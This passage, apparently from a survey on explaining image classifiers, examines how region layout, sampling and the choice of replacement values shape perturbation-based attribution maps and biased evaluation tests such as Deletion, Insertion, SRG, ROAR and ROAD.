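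SEAMS, the method in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026), relies on the filler and on random changes to the image rather than on a smoothness penalty. It optimises a mask at full resolution and fills the removed pixels with a mixture of a blurred copy of the photograph and a distractor, a copy whose shapes and colours are heavily distorted. At every step it randomly crops, rotates, blurs or recolours the combined image, and the mask must still preserve the network's original output. This extends the idea behind jitter, since a fragile pattern is unlikely to survive so many changes.

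The formula for the filler has a side effect. A single number, $\alpha$, sets both the size of the mask and the proportion of distractor in the filler:

$$\text{filler} = \alpha\, x_{\text{distractor}} + (1 - \alpha)\, x_{\text{blur}}$$

Smaller masks score better, which favors lowering $\alpha$ from its starting value of 0.25. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the filler is 95% blur. The smallest masks are therefore tested against the weakest distractor, so the test is not the same for masks of different sizes.

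Trędowicz and colleagues report that the masks are stable across random starts. They also found that vision transformers often needed different pixels from ConvNeXt, a convolutional design, even though the masks preserved the outputs of both about equally well. They infer that the two kinds of network rely on different evidence. But artifacts would also differ between networks, because each network has its own weaknesses. The inference would be stronger if the masks also preserved the outputs with fillers not used in the search.

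## Region size, region shape and sampling

Occlusion, LIME and RISE hide regions laid out in advance, whereas an optimised mask can take many shapes. These three methods measure only the effect of hiding those regions, so the layout limits what the map can show.

### Two cues for one object

Suppose a network recognises a car by its headlights and needs to see only one of them. Its score for "car" is the larger of two equal cues:

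$$f = \max(c_1, c_2)$$

where each cue is worth 0.8 when its headlight is visible and 0 when it is hidden. Hiding either headlight leaves the score at 0.8, and hiding both lowers it to 0.

If the headlights are small and 40 pixels apart, a 20-pixel occlusion window cannot cover both, so the map is blank even though the network uses only the headlights. A 60-pixel window covers both when its centre is in the middle 20 pixels of the gap, and the score then falls by the full 0.8. If the method records each fall at the centre of the window, the map shows a strong response on the bumper and none on the headlights.

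*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that occlusion measures a region's contribution only when everything else is visible. Methods that hide several regions at once sometimes remove one headlight when the other is already hidden. The table shows the credit each cue receives if every cue has its own region and LIME weights all its masks equally.

| Method | Two equivalent cues | Four equivalent cues |
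|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one region at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| LIME | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| RISE | 0.8, against 0.6 for irrelevant pixels | 0.8, against 0.75 for irrelevant pixels |

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values would each give a superpixel 0.8 if it contained all the cues. With RISE, the contrast between cues and background shrinks as the number of cues grows. This happened with Brunke and colleagues' photograph of several goldfish.

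*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) reports the same failure in a search method for very large images. The method searches within a region only if masking it changes the score by more than a threshold. When one of several copies of a target was enough to produce the model's score, the search found one copy out of two, and one out of four. Splitting a single target across four regions did not cause this failure, because masking one piece still changed the score.

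### Window size

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested occlusion on 224-by-224-pixel pictures of a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, windows of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps, because the network still recognised the partly covered ball. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the window until it was larger than the ball, because a larger window can cover the whole ball from more positions. A 53-pixel window can do so from 35 positions in each direction, so the highlighted area is at least 35 pixels wide.

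They then used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and compared maps from a 29-pixel window with maps from windows of 5 to 53 pixels. The average similarity was 0.62 for GoogLeNet and 0.82 for ResNet-50, on an index that equals 1 for identical images. For a photograph filled by a white fence, even the 53-pixel window barely changed the probability, so the map was almost empty.

Changing the occlusion window from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 left the maps looking much the same, with similarities of 0.92 and 0.96, but their localisation errors were less stable. According to the supplement to *SAM*, GoogLeNet's error averaged 0.35, with a typical standard deviation of 0.09 between maps of the same photograph. Networks trained to resist small pixel changes, but not large grey squares, did not give consistently steadier occlusion maps, although they gave much steadier results for meaningful perturbation with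 random starting masks.

Small windows show some things that large ones miss. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), an early paper on prediction difference analysis, found that removing single pixels marked the outlines of objects clearly. But it was hard to interpret which pixels counted for or against the class, so the paper recommends larger patches for that. In an example from *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), occlusion focused on the main subject only when the grey squares were large. A fine map and a coarse map of the same photograph can both be accurate, because the fine map shows the effect of losing a detail and the coarse map shows the effect of losing a whole part.

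### Where the borders fall

Superpixels follow the image instead of a fixed window, but their borders depend on the segmentation algorithm. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) compared four segmentations for LIME on scanned invoices, budgets and forms. Two came from Quickshift and SLIC, common algorithms that group pixels by colour and position. The other two were a regular grid and the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text. They used LIME to explain a ResNet-50, always filled hidden regions with black, and measured how well the rankings from repeated runs agreed.

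| Regions | Rank correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 |
| Text boxes plus a 30 by 10 grid | 0.615 |

Regions that follow the page layout can still give poor results, as the last row shows. Adding a fine grid to the text boxes creates many more regions, so the same number of masks gives a less reliable estimate for each. This probably also explains part of Quickshift's poor result.

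The borders also affected whether LIME revealed a shortcut. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that reveal their category, and earlier studies found that networks lose accuracy when the codes are obscured. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to superpixels that merge the small code with the paper around it. They selected the 15 documents because LIME had found the code using text boxes, so the comparison doesn't measure how often LIME finds a code with SLIC but misses it with text boxes.

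Text boxes also had better Insertion and Deletion scores than SLIC, but such scores are a doubtful way to choose regions. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) found that regular blocks scored best on medical scans, partly because some blocks overlapped the structure the model was outlining. Hiding that structure was bound to change the output, but doctors reading the map would want to know which surrounding anatomy influenced the model. The paper therefore warns that comparing region layouts by these scores mixes attribution quality with how the features are defined.

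### How many masks a map needs

Smaller regions can show more detail, but each added region is another unknown to estimate from the same set of outputs. *The Query Channel* (2026) demonstrates this limit with a photograph of an astronaut and an artificial model that responds to the face. With 800 masked images, a map that used each of about 10,000 pixels as a feature failed to locate the face, while maps with far fewer than 400 superpixels remained close to the correct answer.

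When there are too few masks, irrelevant regions also receive credit by chance. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) calls this saliency misattribution. Suppose RISE uses 50 masks on a 7 by 7 grid, and the output is 1 when a dog's face, which fills one cell, is visible and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant cell is visible in about 25 of the masks, and its score is the share of those 25 that also show the face. The score averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so about one of the 48 irrelevant cells will exceed 0.7. With 4,000 masks, the standard deviation falls to about 0.01.

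LIME's maps also depend on which random masks it draws. When Bansal and colleagues changed only the random seed, which determines the masks, the resulting maps had an average similarity of 0.59 for GoogLeNet and 0.56 for ResNet-50. The maps still scored as very alike on a measure that compares edges, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the superpixels being the same each time. A reader may mistake these stable outlines for a stable explanation, although the importance assigned to the superpixels has changed.

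They also report that changing the number of superpixels varied LIME's Insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed. That ratio compares averages over all 1,735 photographs. Random errors from the seed mostly cancel in such an average, shrinking about 42-fold if they are independent, while a change in the number of superpixels can shift every photograph's score in the same direction. The seed therefore matters much more for a single map than the ratio suggests.

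### More than 300 pipelines

Most comparisons of attribution methods change the regions, the sampling and the formula all at once. Pihlgren and Främling separated these choices by building more than 300 pipelines from interchangeable parts. They explained AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which took nearly a billion runs of the networks. The parts were:

- a 7 by 7 grid or about 49 SLIC superpixels
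- four ways of choosing which regions to hide
- 50, 400 or several thousand masks
- two ways of softening the edges of the hidden regions
- one attribution value for each region, or a separate value for each pixel
- five attribution formulas

The formulas came from LIME, SHAP, RISE, prediction difference analysis and an older method called CIU. CIU was tested only on masks that hide or show one region at a time. Hidden regions were always filled with the mean colour of ImageNet. The maps were scored with the symmetric relevance gain, which is high if removing the lowest-ranked pixels does little harm and removing the highest-ranked ones does a lot. A random map scores about zero.

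| How the masks were chosen | Number of masks | Worst formula | Best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide one region | Up to 50 | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Show one region | Up to 50 | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| Hide each region with probability 0.5 | 50 | 6.8% | 16.0% |
| Hide each region with probability 0.5 | 400 | 22.3% | 24.1% |
| Hide each region with probability 0.5 | 4,000 or 8,000 | 24.0% | 25.8% |
| Hide as few or as many as possible | 50 | 13.3% | 13.3% |
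| Hide as few or as many as possible | 400 | 9.0% | 17.3% |
| Hide as few or as many as possible | 4,000 or 8,000 | 14.7% | 18.8% |

With 400 random masks, changing the formula shifted the score by less than 2 points, while switching from hiding one region at a time to random masks raised it by at least 9. Pihlgren and Främling conclude that the formula, which usually gets the most attention, has the least effect. The identical scores in some rows support this less than they seem to, because several of the formulas are mathematically guaranteed to rank the regions in the same order when a pipeline hides or shows one region at a time.

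The formula matters when there are few masks. With 50 random masks, LIME and SHAP both scored 6.8%, compared with 16.0% for the formulas that take simple averages. A linear fit to 49 regions has 50 unknowns, including the constant, so with only 50 outputs it cannot average out errors.

Random masks also score better than masks chosen to hide as few or as many regions as possible. This holds even with the SHAP formula, whose usual sampling resembles the latter scheme. With 49 regions, only 2,452 masks hide or show two regions or fewer, but 18,424 hide exactly three, so 8,000 masks chosen this way include none that hide between 4 and 45 regions. The scoring test removes pixels in steps of roughly a tenth of the image, so most of its images have an intermediate share of pixels hidden. Random masks are more like those images, which may explain part of their advantage.

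The choice of region and the soft edges had smaller but consistent effects. When hidden regions fade at their borders, one pixel can belong partly to several regions, and its attribution can be a weighted average:

$$w_p = \frac{\sum_s w_s M_s(p)}{\sum_s M_s(p)}$$

where $w_s$ is the attribution of region $s$ and $M_s(p)$ is how strongly the mask for that region affects pixel $p$. The next table leaves out CIU and averages over all the sampling schemes.

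| Regions | One value per region | One value per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 14.6–15.8% | 16.5–17.8% |
| SLIC superpixels | 17.1–18.0% | 17.6–18.8% |

Some of the gain from separate pixel values may come from the test. If all pixels in a region have the same value, the test removes them in an arbitrary order, whereas with the weighted average it removes those near a highly ranked neighbour first. The test also replaces pixels with a mean colour, which is similar to the filler used to make the maps, so these results may not hold for other fillers.

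### Contradictory flood maps

Schlegel and Hänsch varied both the regions and the filler. They explained the predictions of a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel, trained to separate water from background in satellite radar images. The dataset contains about 450 images of 512 by 512 pixels from eleven floods. For each hidden patch, they measured how far the average probability of water fell across the rest of the predicted water area. They excluded the patch because its own pixels would change the most. The score is positive if the patch supported the prediction and negative if it interfered.

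The patches were squares of 8, 32 or 128 pixels, with or without overlap, or superpixels of similar size. Scores fell as the patches got smaller, as expected, because the largest square covers a sixteenth of the image and the smallest only 1/4,096. Patches of different shapes but similar size gave scores in the same range. Large squares often covered both a narrow river and its banks, which made it impossible to separate their contributions, while superpixels followed the river. Without overlap, covering the image takes 16 of the largest squares or 4,096 of the smallest, so the finer map takes about 256 times as long to compute.

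The filler changed where the relevance lay.

| Replacement | Resulting pattern |
|---|---|
| Lowest value in the radar channel | Mostly positive everywhere, with background above water |
| Mean value of the background | Water positive in some scenes and negative in others |
| One value drawn from the surroundings | Like the background mean, with more local variation |
| Patch from another image | Like the background mean, with a sharper contrast between water and background |
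| The patch's own pixels, shuffled | Strongest along the water's edge |

Schlegel and Hänsch filled each patch with either values drawn from its surroundings or a patch from another image, and averaged several random draws. Because most of the dataset is background, both fillers resembled the background mean and amounted to replacing the patch with background.

In scenes with wide rivers, filling with the background mean made the water appear to support the prediction and the background appear to interfere with it. Shuffling the pixels reversed both results. The background mean erases the dark radar signal of water, while shuffling keeps every brightness value and destroys only the arrangement.

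Even with the background mean throughout, the signs depended on the scene. Water supported the prediction in the wide-river scenes and interfered with it in scenes that were almost entirely flooded. Schlegel and Hänsch suggest that the network relies on different cues in different scenes. They found the groups of scenes by plotting seven properties of each image, four of which came from the relevance maps. The clean split between the groups is therefore partly a product of the grouping, but the grouping doesn't explain why both signs occurred.

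To test the faithfulness of attribution maps for a water-segmentation network, researchers removed patches from 44 test images in order of relevance and tracked the Dice score, which measures overlap with the true water area. They could not fill the patches with random noise because the network labelled noisy patches as water regardless of their original content. Instead, they replaced water with the average background value and background with the average water value.

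Maps made with the lowest channel value as filler did badly because they ranked background first. The Dice score stayed near 0.8 until the removal reached the water, which happened after about 60% of the ranked patches in almost entirely flooded scenes and 85% to 95% in scenes with little water. Maps made with the background mean did well where they ranked water first. The Dice score then fell to about 0.3 within the first 30% of removals in wide-river scenes and within the first 10% in scenes with only tiny spots of water. Where these maps ranked background first, the score fell slowly.

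Schlegel and Hänsch found no filler that was most faithful in general, but concluded that maps that rank water first match the network better. The test is biased towards this conclusion because, as its formula is written, the Dice score counts the pixels that the test has just turned from water into background, whereas the relevance scores leave out the hidden patch. A map can correctly show that a stretch of water has little influence on the rest of the prediction and still fail, because removing that stretch directly lowers the Dice score. Maps made with pixel shuffling passed in scenes with small patches of water, but Schlegel and Hänsch suggest that this may be only because shuffling broke up the boundaries there.

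### Comparing the choices

Blücher and colleagues compared fillers, regions and networks without making any maps. Their reliability score, R-OMS (short for reference-out-of-model-scope), measures how well a network still recognises an image as random regions disappear:

$$\text{R-OMS} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} f_{\hat c}\bigl(x_{\pi,s}\bigr)\right]$$

Here $\hat c$ is the class that the network predicted for the full image, and $x_{\pi,s}$ is the image with only the first $s$ of its $n$ regions visible in the random order $\pi$. The score is the probability of the original class, averaged over all numbers of hidden regions. A low score means that this probability falls quickly as regions are hidden, as it does for ResNet-50 when black squares lead it to predict "crossword puzzle".

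They varied one choice at a time and measured how far the score spread.

| Choice | Options | Variation in R-OMS |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Mean colour, a colour from the image, part of another photograph, simple inpainting, diffusion model | 0.188 |
| Number of superpixels | 10 to 500 | 0.074 |
| Model | Two versions of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer | 0.055 |
| Shape of superpixels | Squares, two kinds of SLIC, outlines of whole objects | 0.037 |

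These figures depend on the options tested, and the choices of filler, region size and region shape interact. With simple fillers such as the mean colour, the network performed better when a few large regions were replaced than when many small ones were. With inpainting, it performed better with many small regions, since small gaps are easier to fill convincingly. Regions shaped like whole objects lowered the score for inpainting but raised it for simple fillers, probably because the outline reveals what is missing.

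The diffusion model had the highest scores, close to those for leaving patches out of the transformer. But a filler that redraws the hidden object also scores high, so a high score does not guarantee a faithful map.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Pihlgren and Främling, who stress segmentation and sampling. They used the mean colour as the filler throughout, so their experiment could not detect an effect of changing it. They also kept the number of regions near 49, and so did not test the second-largest source of variation in the table. The two studies measure different things, too. Superpixels that follow an object's border can make a map more precise without making the masked images easier to recognise, which would explain why shape affected one study's score but hardly affected the other's. R-OMS always hides regions in random order, so it can't be used to compare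 sampling schemes.

A further experiment by Blücher and colleagues compares the effect of the filler with the effect of which combinations of regions are hidden, using maps of 25 superpixels and the symmetric relevance gain as the score. With simple inpainting as the filler, Shapley values, which average over many combinations of regions, scored 0.47. Hiding one region at a time scored 0.33, and adding one region at a time to a fully hidden image scored 0.25. Switching the Shapley values from inpainting to the mean colour lowered their score less, to 0.40, even though the test used inpainting and so favoured maps made with it. In this comparison, the combinations of regions mattered more than the filler.

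## How tests of attribution maps depend on the replacement

Much of the evidence about which perturbation gives the best maps comes from removal tests such as Deletion and Insertion. These tests must also replace the removed pixels with something, so using them to compare fillers requires first choosing a filler for the test itself.

Deletion starts from the photograph and replaces its pixels with filler, beginning with those the map ranks highest. Insertion starts from an image of pure filler and restores the photograph's pixels in the same order. If $D_k$ is the photograph with its top $k$ pixels replaced, and $I_k$ is the filler image with those $k$ pixels restored, then the two scores for an image of $n$ pixels are the average outputs

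$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f(D_k) \qquad\qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f(I_k)$$

A good map should make the output fall quickly in Deletion and rise quickly in Insertion, so a lower Deletion score and a higher Insertion score are better. Some versions of Deletion leave out the intact photograph, $D_0$. Omitting it does not affect the ranking of maps, because they all start from the same photograph.

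### Scoring the three-pixel example

The three-pixel image has brightness $(0, 0.5, 1)$, so its score $3(1 - x_1) + x_3$ is 4. Integrated gradients ranks the third pixel highest with a black baseline and the first pixel highest with a white one. Suppose a test removes the pixels in the order 3, 2, 1 for the black-baseline map and 1, 2, 3 for the white-baseline map.

With black filler, replacing the pixels in the order 3, 2, 1 gives the outputs 4, 3, 3 and 3, which average 3.25. The order 1, 2, 3 gives 4, 4, 4 and 3, which average 3.75, because the first pixel is already black and the model ignores the second. With white filler, the order 3, 2, 1 gives 4, 4, 4 and 1, and the order 1, 2, 3 gives 4, 1, 1 and 1.

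| Filler in the test | Map | Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black baseline | 3, 2, 1 | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| Black | White baseline | 1, 2, 3 | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| White | Black baseline | 3, 2, 1 | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| White | White baseline | 1, 2, 3 | 1.75 | 3.25 |

On both tests, the map made with a given filler colour scores best when the test uses that same filler. Two pixels tie for last place in each map, and breaking the ties the other way changes some scores but not which map scores best.

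In any linear model, no attribution map gets a lower deletion score than integrated gradients with the test's filler as its baseline. If pixel $i$ has slope $w_i$, replacing its value $x_i$ with the filler value $x'_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, regardless of which pixels have already been replaced. The deletion score is lowest when the pixels that lower the output most are replaced first. Integrated gradients with the baseline $x'$ ranks the pixels in this order because its attribution for pixel $i$ is also $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$.

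*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) states two results of this kind for linear models. The first is that gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all reach the lowest possible Deletion score when the filler is zero. All four methods then rank pixels by $w_i x_i$. The published proof drops a minus sign, but its conclusion is correct.

The second result concerns a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel. The paper names plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which both rank pixels by $w_i$, as the best methods, but the reverse ranking is actually best. The noise averages 0.5, so it changes the output by $0.5\,w_i$ on average, and starting with the largest slopes pushes the output up. In the three-pixel example, where the slopes are $-3$, 0 and 1, the gradient order 3, 2, 1 gives average outputs of 4, 4.5, 4.5 and 3 and a Deletion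 score of 4. The reverse order gets a better score of 3. The gradient ranking would be best only for noise that darkens pixels on average. Despite this error, the paper is right that the best order depends on the filler, since pixel 3 should go first with zero and pixel 1 with this noise.

### Matching fillers in real networks

Experiments on networks, which are not linear, show a similar advantage for baselines that match the test's replacement. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified photographs using several baselines, then replaced the top-ranked pixels with either the mean colour or a blurred copy. Baselines of training images or uniform noise beat most others, but the blurred baseline did equally well when the test also blurred the pixels.

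The article's second test replaced a whole box of pixels around the map's centre of mass, because a missing pixel's neighbours reveal much of its value. All the baselines then scored about the same, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. This test can hardly distinguish a good map from a meaningless one, because the object in a photograph and the centre of mass of random noise are both usually near the middle.

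Blücher and colleagues directly measured the effect of using the same filler for the map and the test. They computed Shapley values for ResNet-50 with four fillers and tested every map with all four. For each test, the table shows how far each map's symmetric relevance gain fell below that of the map made with the test's filler.

| Filler in the test | Map: mean colour | Map: part of another photograph | Map: colour from the image | Map: simple inpainting |
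|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| Part of another photograph | 0.065 | 0 | 0.061 | 0.072 |
| Colour from the image | 0.007 | −0.002 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Simple inpainting | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0 |

The matching map won in three rows and nearly tied in the other. These differences could decide a close comparison between methods, but not every comparison. When the test used simple inpainting to fill hidden regions, even the worst mismatched Shapley map beat LRP, the best method that makes its map without hiding regions, by 0.40 to 0.35.

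### Rankings under eleven fillers

Picard and colleagues examined how much the filler changes the ranking of attribution methods. They applied over 15 methods to a ResNet-50's predictions on more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs, then ran the Deletion test with eleven fillers, including single colours, noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled spatial frequencies. The rankings changed so much that Picard and colleagues warn that a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing the filler.

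Insertion ranked the methods much more consistently, but they don't regard this as a sign of reliability. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of filler, and about 80% of its score came from out-of-distribution images, which they identified by measuring each altered image's distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. They argue that Insertion rewards whichever map makes the image look normal to the network soonest, which would explain why the filler matters less. Insertion depended more on the filler with a vision transformer than with ResNet-50.

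Most of the Deletion score came from a few early steps, when the photograph was still nearly complete. Every map starts Deletion with the same high output, so these steps add a lot to every score without separating good maps from bad ones. This early concentration therefore doesn't show where the maps differ, or that Deletion is more trustworthy than Insertion.

The fillers that removed more information, as measured by the fall in the network's class scores, also pushed the images further out of distribution. Generated content has the same problem, because it can restore what the test removed. Picard and colleagues show two very different masks, one random and one structured, from which a diffusion model reconstructed nearly the same scene, so deletion would give the corresponding maps similar scores.

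### A filler made for each model

A neutral filler should not suggest any class, yet a ResNet-50 confidently classified most of the usual fillers when they covered the whole image. Picard and colleagues therefore compute a filler for each network. They search for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert h(x') \rVert^2$$

where $h(x')$ is the list of values entering the network's last layer. If all of these are zero, the last layer outputs only its built-in constants. To keep the image somewhat like a photograph, the search holds the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset and adjusts only the positions of the waves. The resulting images varied greatly among nine networks, which supports the view that no single picture looks empty to all of them.

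This filler balanced removing information and staying in distribution better than the others did. Much of that success follows from how it was made. Zeros entering the last layer keep the class scores low and limit the distance to the nearest training image, so the search optimises nearly the same quantities that the comparison measures. The search also makes only the complete filler image neutral, while Deletion and Insertion mix pieces of it with a photograph. Brunke and colleagues found with simpler fill images that a neutral response to the whole does not guarantee a neutral response to the pieces.

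### Checks that remove no pixels

Judging maps by eye requires no replacement values, but people tend to prefer maps that highlight what they themselves would use. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* demonstrates this with decoy MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits in which the top left corner encodes the digit $y$ as a brightness of $255 \times y/9$. A network trained on these images was more than 99% accurate, and removing the corner patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it.

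The article compared two maps for this network. An edge detector with some smoothing, which does not use the network, neatly outlined the digit. Expected gradients marked the corner. A person judging by eye would probably choose the edge detector's map, but only the expected gradients map shows what the network learned.

Comparing maps with human annotations has the same weakness. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, changed a linear digit classifier so that the top left pixel made the largest contribution to every class. The change raised all the class scores equally, so the predictions and the accuracy of 79.51% stayed the same. The share of maps whose strongest pixel fell inside the box around the digit dropped from 100% to 0%, even though the maps described the model exactly before and after the change.

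Model-randomisation checks compare a trained network's map with the map of the same network after its weights are replaced with random numbers. If the two look alike, the method may be responding mainly to the image. These checks catch methods that act as edge detectors, and Shih and colleagues used one to discover that a generator was determining their maps. They would not catch most artifacts caused by the filler. If black squares make only the trained network predict "crossword puzzle", the artifact disappears when the weights change, so the two maps differ and the method passes.

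An accurate map can also fail the check. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes another altered version of MNIST, in which scattered noise encodes the digit. Expected gradients produced similar maps for a network with over 99% accuracy and an untrained one, because the trained network used the scattered pixels.

### Combining both removal orders

Symmetric relevance gain keeps the filler but changes how the test uses it. Blücher and colleagues proposed this measure after comparing 40 test set-ups, which combined five fillers, four superpixel counts and two versions of ResNet-50. They used each set-up to rank the same attribution methods on 100 photographs. Across the 40 set-ups, removing the most important regions first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23.

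One example compares integrated gradients, LRP and plain gradients. When parts of training photographs replaced the removed regions, integrated gradients ranked first of the three if the most important regions were removed first, and last if the least important were removed first. When a diffusion model filled in the regions instead, integrated gradients ranked last in the first test and first in the second.

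Blücher and colleagues trace the disagreement to the score of a random ranking, which is the R-OMS score. Suppose a harsh filler leaves the original class with an average probability of 0.2 when regions disappear in random order. Removing the most important regions first can improve on this by at most 0.2, so there is little room to separate good methods from bad ones. Removing the least important first leaves room for an improvement of 0.8. A gentle filler with a random score of 0.8 has the opposite effect. Symmetric relevance gain adds the two improvements:

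$$\text{SRG} = (L - R) + (R - M) = L - M$$

where $R$ is the random score, $M$ the score with the most important regions removed first, and $L$ the score with the least important removed first. The random score cancels out, and the highest possible gain is always 1. Since $L$ uses the same images as Insertion in reverse order, the gain equals Insertion minus Deletion.

The 40 set-ups produced only 7 rankings with this measure, and these differed only in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods. For LRP, the variance of the score across the set-ups was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two separate improvements.

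Picard and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 attribution methods and 10 fillers and found that the rankings still depended on the filler. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues had used too few fillers that remove a lot of information. Comparing more methods may also have contributed, because methods with similar scores can easily swap ranks.

The three-pixel example shows that the measure can fail even when scores are not close. With black filler, the gain is 0.5 for the black-baseline map and −0.5 for the white-baseline map. With white filler, the gain is −1.5 for the black-baseline map and 1.5 for the white-baseline map. Even after the random score is subtracted, the map whose baseline matches the filler has the higher gain.

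In *Evaluate with the Inverse*, Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne extend the subtraction to other measures of explanation quality by comparing each map with one that ranks the features in reverse. For a small dataset with ten features, they could score all 3,628,800 possible rankings. On average, the new measure put 85% of pairs of rankings in the same order as the original. They wanted this agreement, but it means that if a filler makes the original measure score the wrong map higher, the new measure will usually do the same.

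### Retraining on the altered images

A map can also do well in a removal test because of the spatial pattern of the pixels removed. Wang and Wang compared random masking with Grad-CAM, a method that marks broad regions using the last convolutional layer of a network. At first, VGG-16's score fell faster when they masked random pixels than when they masked the pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest, so by this test the random pixels were more important.

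Wang and Wang noticed that the methods with the best scores scattered holes across the image, while Grad-CAM removed connected areas. They then masked random pixels within the area that Grad-CAM ranked highest. The score fell faster than with either Grad-CAM or fully random masking, so both the removed content and the scattering lowered it.

ROAR, short for remove and retrain, tries to eliminate the second kind of damage by teaching a network to expect the filler. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, run it as follows:

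1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and repeat this five times.
4. Measure the average accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means a better map.

Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs shows why retraining matters. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained only on complete photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, while networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still present, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images with replaced pixels.

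With retraining, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than random rankings. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that averages the squares of the noisy maps and one that takes their variance, did much better.

One objection to ROAR is that it retrains the network, so it tests a different network from the one the maps explain. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original network uses only the first. An accurate map ranks the first feature highest, but after ROAR removes it, the new network learns to use the second and accuracy barely drops. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that the accurate map would then score poorly.

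Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the network and that pixels can carry duplicate information. They reply that testing several levels of removal should reveal a sharp drop in accuracy once all the copies are gone. Such a drop would show that the copies were informative, but not which one the original network used.

### Clues in the shape of the mask

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the holes. Suppose the object is on the left of the picture in one class and on the right in another. A good map leads ROAR to remove the object, but the new network can still identify the class by which side the hole is on. ROAR then gives the map a bad score because the network's accuracy stays high.

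Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 on nothing but the masks, which show where pixels were removed but contain no picture. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the complete images. They express the effect as an identity:

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

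Here $I$ is the amount of information that two variables share, $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image. The left side governs the accuracy that ROAR measures. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to assess. The second is the information in the mask's shape, and the third is the part of that information that cannot be recovered from the altered image. With a single filler colour, the missing pixels are easy to identify, so the third term is close to zero and all the information in the mask's shape affects the result.

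Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It fills each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, using a weight of $1/6$ for each direct neighbour and $1/12$ for each diagonal one. If some neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot detect the averaging.

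Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods with each filler and measured the agreement between different versions of the test.

| Versions compared | Rank correlation, single colour | Rank correlation, neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most or least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most or least important first, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
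| With or without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining now made little difference, so they dropped it, which cut the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds. Two tests can still agree and be wrong, though, if they share a bias. Like a blurred baseline, neighbour averages also barely change a smooth area, so the test is likely to undervalue a map that correctly marks such an area as important.

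Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that affects both ROAR and ROAD. They blurred attribution maps without using the network or the photographs, so the blurred maps could not contain more information about the network than the originals. Yet blurring with a Gaussian filter improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

This result alone does not prove that the tests are wrong, because blurring can average out noise in a map and make its existing information easier to use. Song and colleagues have stronger evidence from masks that contain no information about the network. On photographs of 200 bird species, they removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle and retrained the network each time.

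| Share of pixels removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

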